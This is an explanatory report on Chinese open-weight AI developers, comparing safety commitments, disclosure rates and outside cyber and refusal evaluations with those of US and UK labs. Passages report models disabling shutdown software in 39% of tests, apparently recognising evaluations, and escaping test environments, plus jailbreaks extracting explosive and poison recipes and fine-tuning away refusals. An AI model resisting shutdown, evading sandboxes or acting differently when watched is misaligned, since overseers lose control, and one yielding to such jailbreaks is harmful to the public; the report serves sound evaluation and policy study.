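# Chinese frontier AI developers and international safety norms: openness, national policy and export controls

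## Who the developers are and what open weights mean

Chinese companies make the strongest AI models that anyone can download. These are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once they are published, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of the model, alter it and sell products built on it. The companies' main American and British competitors mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

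Safety norms for such models developed largely around companies that sell access to them. Under these norms, a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, publishes the results, and adds protections or holds the model back if they are bad. The norms are mostly voluntary, and they are hard to apply once thousands of strangers have copies of a model. The US and Chinese governments have complicated matters further by starting to restrict which AI technology may leave their countries.

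### The developers

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief on Chinese open models, counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Eight of the most prominent companies, with their flagships as of early December 2026:

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its current model is V4.1-Flash, with public weights. DeepSeek (2026) announced it in September and plans a larger V4.1-Pro.
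- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, is also China's leading cloud provider and makes the Qwen models. Its flagship since 16 November is Qwen4-Max, whose weights stay closed, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Alibaba has promised smaller Qwen4 models with open weights but gave no date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026).
- Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. The weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, have been public since 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked it first among open-weight models on 3 December.
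- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and has money from state entities as well as from big technology companies. Its flagship is GLM-5.3. A Chinese summary of a report by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), groups it with the leading open models.
- MiniMax is a start-up whose MiniMax-M3 was among the four strongest downloadable models in July, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026).
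- Tencent, the maker of WeChat, has a new model called Hy4, which entered two public leaderboards in November, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the models behind it.
- StepFun is a smaller start-up with a model family called Step.

Meinhardt and colleagues list Tencent, ByteDance and StepFun among the companies that were pursuing open models in 2025. It is unclear whether the weights of their current flagship models are public. The general claim that Chinese developers publish their best models is therefore too strong, even without considering Alibaba.

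Chinese developers are usually compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and with Google DeepMind, which is based in London and belongs to Google's American parent company. All three sell access to their flagship models (GPT, Claude and Gemini) and keep the weights private. But American companies have also released open-weight models. OpenAI released two in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Amazon published the weights of a large model called Ergo on 1 December 2026.

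Raschka measured how far downloadable models trail closed ones by counting the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. DeepSeek-R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

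Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a gloomier estimate for China, with the gap possibly heading towards nine months. It also cites an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 47. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the same index had Kimi at 55 in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The company behind the index changed its tests in between, which probably explains much of the drop. The record so far suggests a gap of roughly two to six months. All these indices average over many skills, so a particular skill, such as hacking, may reach downloadable models sooner or later than that.

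### Open weights and hosted access

With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. A user types into a website or app, or a customer's software sends a request through an API (an interface between programs). The model runs on the server, and only the answer comes back. The developer can check each request and answer, look for patterns of abuse across accounts, and cut a customer off. It can also replace one model with another. On 10 September 2026, for example, DeepSeek gave customers four days' notice that requests for its older V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash.

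When a model has open weights, users can download its files. DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, and the page includes ready-made commands for downloading it and starting it on the user's own server. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, which take up roughly 550 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. That is too much for a laptop, but a university, a company or anyone willing to rent a high-end server can run it. Many developers also publish smaller models for weaker machines.

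According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, developers who release open weights usually keep the training data, data-preparation pipelines and training code private. Many specialists therefore refuse to call such models "open source", a term they reserve for releases that would let an outsider study and rebuild the entire model. Chinese state media do use the term, but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that for AI models it mainly means open weights.

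Only some safeguards come with downloaded weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, changes the weights, so its effects are included in the download. But the new holder can weaken or remove the refusals through fine-tuning, a further round of training, using examples of compliance. Filters and monitoring are separate programs that stay on the developer's servers. Downloaders can install their own filters, and a careful company will, but someone who wants the model for an attack won't.

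Meinhardt and colleagues cite investigators who removed the political censorship from Chinese models fairly easily, and safety researchers who got past DeepSeek's guardrails with little trouble. Clever prompts also get past the guardrails of hosted models, but those models' developers can see the attempts and respond.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight release. It can delete the download page, but by then copies remain on other sites, on private machines and in models that other people have built from the original. Users have made more than 170,000 such derivatives from Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Hugging Face report. No developer has a list of who holds its weights, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source tracks where open models run. If a tester finds a dangerous ability after launch, the developer of a hosted model can add a filter the same day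 or switch the model off, while the developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but cannot make users adopt it.

Many models are offered first through an API and later as open weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still monitor how people used the model and could have decided not to release the weights.

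Open weights still have benefits. A hospital or ministry can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and can keep using it even if the developer retires it. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, which helps safety work. But these benefits require running the model oneself or trusting whoever runs it, and many people use DeepSeek or Qwen through the company's app, which puts their data on the company's servers.

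### Why Chinese companies chose openness

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese developers were now both behind and short of hardware.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the weights of its Llama family of models. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, calls Llama 2, released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Llama or its design. As users of Llama, these laboratories had seen how giving a model away helps a company's reputation.

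A company that trails also has less to lose by publishing. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as fast followers who gained trust by publishing their weights and designs, and who gave up revenue in return for users and recognition around the world. Lack of trust was an obstacle abroad, since a foreign business may not want its data on a Chinese server. Open weights let it use the model without putting any data there. Researchers at the Chinese laboratories also had their own reason to favor open releases, which earned them standing among colleagues elsewhere.

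Competition then made licence terms more favourable to users. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but R1 followed a month later under the MIT licence with no such limits. Baidu released Ernie 4.5 as an open model in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of the most vocal Chinese defenders of closed models. By September 2025 Qwen had passed Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether open releases are profitable. The companies hope that users of free models will buy their other services, which is easier for Alibaba, with its cloud business, than for DeepSeek or Z.ai.

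The Chinese state encouraged all this, but no one has shown that it gave orders to do so. A 2017 national AI plan praised open source, and the government's later diplomatic initiatives present open models as a way to share AI with poorer countries. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) makes that case at length, against Western companies that keep their technology closed. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek rose with little or no direct state support, and that official recognition came only after its V3 model had drawn wide attention. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source but also warned about the advance of AI in the same speech, The Wire China (2026) reported.

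How much each motive weighed inside the companies is partly guesswork. Developers talk about community and access, while the commercial explanation comes mostly from outside observers. Alibaba's behaviour fits the commercial explanation fairly well. It has long run two lines of Qwen models, open ones and larger closed ones named Max, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. Alibaba first published the weights of a Max-sized model in August 2026, about two weeks after Moonshot published those of Kimi K3. Three months later Alibaba closed its flagship again. It seems to decide model by model whether openness serves its business, though the timing alone doesn't prove this.

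### Terms for measuring and restricting models

Most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model contains many small sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Their size is therefore given as two figures. Total parameters are all the numbers the model has learned, and active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, less than 4%, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Alibaba unveils 'largest, most capable' AI model Qwen3.8-Max*. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes, so the design appeals to companies that are short of chips.

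Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.3 × 10¹³, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk put the largest Chinese models at roughly that level in October 2026. Because the rule counts only active parameters, compute can make a mixture-of-experts model look weaker than it is. A regulatory threshold set in FLOP will cover different models from one set in total parameters.

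Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. DeepSeek openly used outputs from its own R1 model to train smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, to reason step by step. Distillation is contentious when a developer uses the outputs of a competitor's model without permission.

A dangerous-capability test measures how capable a model is of helping someone do serious harm or of escaping human control. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, and found that it could do so for six releases. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls for stronger protections when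 a model could significantly help people trying to make biological or chemical weapons.

An export control is a rule that bans sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips since October 2022. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of the country's most advanced models, including their weights.

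## What developers in China, the US and the UK promise and publish on safety

AI developers in all three countries have promised in writing to test their models for serious dangers and to tell the public about the risks. The information they publish varies much more than their promises do.

### Two sets of promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Singer reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and doubts that those companies stayed away for lack of interest. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety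 Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by November 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades the developers.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed their own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. An industry alliance issued the commitments, and CAICT, a state think tank, runs the alliance's secretariat. The English copy in a policy archive, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. It also lists DeepSeek and MiniMax as "DeepQuest" and "Xiyu", after their Chinese company names. It does not list StepFun or Moonshot. Moonshot, the maker of the strongest open-weight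 model of late 2026, was not an original signatory of the Seoul commitments either.

Singer thinks that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text, since some of the wording is identical. China often launches a domestic version of an international rule before converging with it, Singer adds, because an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if it has Chinese roots. The full Seoul text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the two compare like this:

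| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats; risk assessment before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | Before each release or update; for large models, mainly reasoning, decisions, and performance in fields such as health care, finance and law |
| Unacceptable risk | Thresholds set in advance; no development or deployment if the company cannot keep risk below them | "Realistic" risk baselines; no promise to stop |
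| Transparency | A published safety framework and public reporting on it, except for sensitive details; more information for home governments | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks, through model documentation or service agreements |
| Internal organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources; governance under continuous review | A named head of safety and specialised teams |
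| Open weights | Nothing beyond protecting unreleased weights | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |

Red-teaming means attacking one's own model to learn what an attacker could get out of it. The Chinese clause covers every release and update, while the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. But the Chinese clause directs testers mostly to ordinary reliability, so they would catch a model that gives bad medical advice but might never check whether it can help someone grow a pathogen.

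The most important difference is in the row on unacceptable risk. A Seoul signer promises, in the extreme case, to give up a model that it cannot make safe enough, and the UK government put this clause near the top of its announcement. A Chinese signer, by contrast, could test a model, get an alarming result, describe the risk in the documentation and release the weights without breaking any of its promises. The two texts are much closer on transparency and internal organisation, though the Chinese signers make a more concrete promise on organisation, which is to put a named person in charge.

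The Chinese text also covers open-source releases. The Seoul agreement doesn't, which is odd given that Meta signed it. The word "appropriate" does little to fill this gap, because each company decides what is appropriate.

In July 2025, CAICT and its partners presented a revised version of the 2024 commitments in Shanghai. Members of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research bodies working on AI safety, launched the new text, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). Under a new seventh commitment, companies are to share with foreign counterparts their experience of assessing risks. They also promise to assess how people might misuse frontier systems in high-risk settings, which brings the text closer to the Seoul commitments. In 2024 the signers had promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), but the new version omits that phrase.

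Neither agreement provides for an inspector, a penalty or a way to complain. Companies that signed the Seoul agreement were to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR later counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Since twenty had signed by then, at least eight had missed the deadline or published nothing that METR counted. Z.ai's status is unclear because the Future of Life Institute recorded it as having published a framework and still putting it into practice, but METR did not include it among the twelve.

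CAICT said it would follow up the Chinese commitments with disclosures and tests. A reader commenting at AI Frontiers, an online magazine, pointed to a CAICT web page where DeepSeek and other signers explained in July 2025 how they had kept their promises. A company's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but the institute also relied on the companies' survey answers when it found that Anthropic and xAI had "substantially implemented" their frameworks.

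Voluntary promises have a mixed record in the United States too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight promises from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report on new frontier models. Chinese law has no equivalent requirement for dangerous capabilities.

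### 857 Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). It covered every release SemiAnalysis could find from 2021 to 15 September 2026, 857 models in all. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for the specific model released in 31 cases (3.6%). Nine of those models (1.1% of the total) had such results by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

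Antipov (2026) reported in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that another sixteen results came out after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The remaining six of the 31 have no clear date. Thirteen releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, presumably because their developers said something about safety but too vaguely to count.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models, noted the date, licence and availability of weights for each, and read the model cards, launch notes and technical reports. It applied a fairly strict standard, requiring a number or a substantive finding on harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). A general statement that the company had trained or tested the model for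 safety did not count, and a result for a flagship did not count for other sizes of the same model.

That last rule lowers the percentage. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3 in eight sizes in April 2025. A company that thoroughly tests the largest of eight models and publishes everything gets credit for only one release in eight, though the smaller models are probably less dangerous.

The small variants inflate the number of releases, perhaps by a lot, but a rough calculation suggests that most model families still came out with no safety result. If the 857 releases came in families of five, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, 18% of families would have a published result and about 5% would have had one at launch. With families of ten, the figures would be 36% and about 10%. Both estimates are generous to the companies, because several results may belong to one family.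 Excluding all 116 research models raises the share of releases with a result only slightly, from 3.6% to 4.2% (31 out of 741).

Old releases can't explain the gap. Antipov's data start in 2021, when hardly anyone published such tests and no Chinese company had promised to. But Antipov also reports that 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had no published result. Reasoning models only appeared in late 2024, so most of them came out after the Chinese commitments.

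Of the nine launch-day documents, only four described how the model behaves when someone asks for something harmful, and only three covered cyberattack or biological capabilities. GLM-5.3's came closest to a proper dangerous-capability assessment. SemiAnalysis concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That finding is better evidence than the 1.1% because it concerns the models that matter most and doesn't depend on how variants are counted.

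SemiAnalysis warned readers not to turn its company percentages into a safety ranking, since companies name and number their versions differently. It also did not count American releases. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Under the same rules, GPT-4.1 would count as having no disclosure and Gemini 2.5 Pro as having a late one. American companies also release many small, audio and image models that few people would think of testing for bioweapons risks. An American figure would therefore fall well below 100%, but nobody knows how far. Without comparable figures, the 3.6% for Chinese developers can't show how much worse they are than anyone else.

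### Tests that stay private

SemiAnalysis measured what companies publish, but a company can run safety tests without publishing the results. According to Arab48, DeepSeek states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming and has internal systems for managing risk.

Evaluations that CAICT released in July 2025 are also direct evidence of unpublished results. They covered fifteen models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk, which leaves two elsewhere on the scale. CAICT anonymises most of its results, so users don't know which models did badly, although its testers and presumably the companies do.

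The share of Chinese models that someone has tested must therefore be well above 3.6%. This weakens the charge that the companies don't care about safety, but unpublished tests are much less help to the people who run the models. A hospital that downloads a model becomes its operator and has to decide which filters to install, and it can't base that decision on results it hasn't seen. A developer that hosts its own model can at least act on its private results, whereas one that releases the weights and withholds the results leaves operators without the information they need to run the model safely.

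Outside groups, some of them Chinese, have begun to fill this gap with their own tests. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including blackmail scenarios. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun used the public API and received no money, computing time or special access from DeepSeek. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

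A group led by Fudan University in Shanghai has also tested American and Chinese models side by side. Its safety report (Ma and colleagues, 2026) names six models in the title, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. This shows that researchers in China can name Chinese models in a safety report. SemiAnalysis looked only at developers' own documents, so work like this would not have raised its figures.

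Developers sometimes publish unflattering safety figures. DeepSeek's technical papers show that its model gave in to jailbreaks up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. Nobody would have had this figure to check if DeepSeek had not published it. DeepSeek said that an additional risk-control system dealt with the problem. Testers at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, then tried DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, and got usable instructions for explosives and poisons within about five minutes. Their trial was informal and in English, not a systematic evaluation.

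### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

The three leading closed developers each have a frontier safety framework. For most flagship models, they also publish test results in a system card, which Google calls a model card. Each framework sets a level for each dangerous ability at which the company would need stronger protections. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and added regular public risk reports.

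System cards can be very detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers had published by July 2025. Anthropic gave seven pages to cyberattacks, with results on 58 capture-the-flag challenges, three simulated networks and 39 tasks from a public benchmark. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a deliberately weak program and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI published biology results beside the scores of human experts and other models. Neither Z.ai nor xAI, Elon Musk's American company, had published anything on biology by then.

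This much detail lets an outside specialist see which tests a company ran and argue about whether they were hard enough. Hardly any Chinese release has included it. The Indian Express is rightly more cautious in its comparison, crediting the American companies with safety reports for only "some" major launches.

The documents also leave the companies to choose the tests, run most of them and decide what the results mean. In mid-2025 Anthropic tracked cyber capabilities without a formal threshold, so even a very high score would not have automatically triggered stronger protections. The 2026 rewrite of its policy dropped a promise to hold back models unless adequate safeguards were ready in advance. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both companies signed the Seoul clause about not deploying a model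 they can't make safe enough, and these two provisions are hard to reconcile with it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses evidence up to early November of that year, found that even the best companies it graded lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing the risks of the systems they were building. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades reflect what it thinks a responsible company should do. Still, the gaps it names are easy to find in the companies' own documents.

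Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than safety. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about training data, computing power, testing and the use of their models. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier, though the questions and the list of companies had also changed. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. All three are American, so disclosure varies widely among US companies.

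DeepSeek got partial credit at best on some questions where it had disclosed a fair amount. For example, it has said that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pre-training. But Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* criticizes DeepSeek for not separating pages it collected itself from datasets that already existed.

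### GLM-5.2 under outside tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a European nonprofit, then gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

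SaferAI got no refusals, though a developer that had tried to set any limit on help with cyberattacks or dual-use biology would expect at least a few. This doesn't by itself prove that Z.ai skipped safety training. Security researchers attack software as part of their job, and many dual-use biology questions come from people developing vaccines, so a model that refuses all such requests is less useful to them.

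Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, and their results support the first half of SaferAI's finding. CAISI (2026), the US testing centre, finished its assessment on 8 July and judged the model roughly as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British AISI called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing and placed it near Opus 4.6 or the older Opus 4.5, depending on the task, which makes it four to seven months behind. Anyone could therefore download roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic had been selling since the winter and use it without a company monitoring the requests.

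CAISI's full report compares its results with Z.ai's claims. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model for coding and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, higher than CAISI's overall estimate. Z.ai had reported no cyber results, so the public learned about the model's hacking ability from foreign governments and a nonprofit, weeks after the weights were released.

Refusals matter less for an open-weight model than they seem to, because people who download it can train it to stop refusing. To guard against determined misuse, the developer has to find out how dangerous the model is before deciding whether to release it.

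### Is it China or is it openness?

The comparison between GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and Opus 4.7, an American closed one, does not separate the effect of country from that of openness. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* quotes Meinhardt and colleagues as seeing "some evidence" that Chinese developers may be less focused on AI safety risks than American ones. Testing this properly requires American open models and Chinese closed ones.

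A Stanford benchmark called AIR-Bench offers a rough check. Researchers give each model harmful requests drawn from government rules and company policies, and a higher score means that it more often declines them. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists these averages for models from 2025:

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
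| GPT-5 | US | Closed | 0.93 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | US | Closed | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | China | Open | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US/UK | Closed | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | Open | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | Open | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | US | Closed | 0.40 |

The three Chinese models average 0.61 and the other five 0.74. The four open models average 0.63 and the four closed ones 0.74. With only eight models, and no closed Chinese one, neither gap means much. The differences between companies are far larger. Alibaba's open model, Qwen3, scored higher than Google's closed one and nearly twice as high as xAI's. In the category that includes attacks on computer systems, the DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI models all scored around 0.3, while Qwen3 scored 0.61 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 0.55.

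The benchmark measures only refusals, and all of these models are now old. But its results make it hard to argue that a model will comply with every request just because it is Chinese or has open weights. Closed weights help only if the developer watches for misuse and steps in. In an informal test, the China Media Project got dangerous recipes out of Qwen-3-Max, one of Alibaba's closed models, with a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. OpenAI also terminated the testers' accounts after a single attempt.

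The best American comparison for pre-release testing is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. The company filtered some dangerous chemical and biological material out of the training data. It then fine-tuned the larger model to comply with harmful requests and trained it further on biology and on hacking challenges, to see how dangerous the model could become if a capable attacker altered it.

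OpenAI reported that this deliberately corrupted version stayed below its own "High" risk level in both areas and did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. It also found that the model might slightly improve on the biological abilities of other open models. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method before release, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision, and a better-funded attacker might have got further. The test is still relevant to open-weight developers because it measures what the model can do after someone has removed the safeguards.

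Other American open releases came with much less information about safety testing. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned expert-designed tests on chemical, biological and other weapons but gave no numbers and hardly any details, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison. This is closer to what Chinese developers usually publish than to what OpenAI published for gpt-oss. Developers can therefore test open models thoroughly and publish the results, but American developers don't always do so.

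Nationality may still matter indirectly. A company under California law, with employees and investors who expect a system card, has reasons to publish that a Hangzhou start-up lacks. Money may matter too. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI, and serious biology testing takes specialists, laboratories and time. A lack of money can't excuse ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba, which are as rich as many of their American competitors.

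By late 2026 some Chinese developers had begun to change their practices. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for a time because of its hacking ability. OpenAI had made the same kind of decision with gpt-oss. In October *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, almost two years after the company's cloud business had promised to set up safety teams.

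## Kimi K3 and the removal of hacking skills from Chinese models

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, was better at cyberattacks than the previous best open-weight model. Moonshot then removed material on hacking from the training data for K3.1 Pro, released in October. Tencent did much the same with Hy4 in November, and Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

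K3 launched on 16 July, at first only as a hosted model. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot called it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing bodies published their results on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot could still have withheld the weights then, but it released them.

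One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, called an exploit. It earns partial credit for progress toward the top of the scale, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

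The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would keep a human expert busy for roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. These were the results, with the ExploitBench percentages as given by Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*:

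| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest US models managed six and seven. One success shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to pin down its success rate, which could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 40%. The average number of steps is a better guide to how the models compare. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access and tells it to attack. Real networks are usually harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms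 and a deliberately planted route to the end.

The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum ability. K3's safeguards stayed on but never stopped it from attempting an attack. The table therefore compares the models' abilities and overstates the advantage an ordinary attacker would get from using a US model. A US company's customer has to get past filters to use a model's full hacking skill, while anyone who downloads K3 can use all of its skill.

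K3's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the two bodies could run. Their overall cyber rating for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks.

According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a US security firm reported in August that K3 had left a British test environment, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently left theirs.

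### A lag of four to seven months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The estimate comes from tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and does not cover K3. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from jobs for a technically minded beginner to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. It then compared each with an older closed model that had similar results and counted the months between the two releases. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. For most of 2025, the same kind of comparison had given a lag of six to ten months.

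The gap looks wider on long attacks. In "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has only a few simulated networks, and because a model with the hacking skill for the next step may still stall if it loses track of a long plan.

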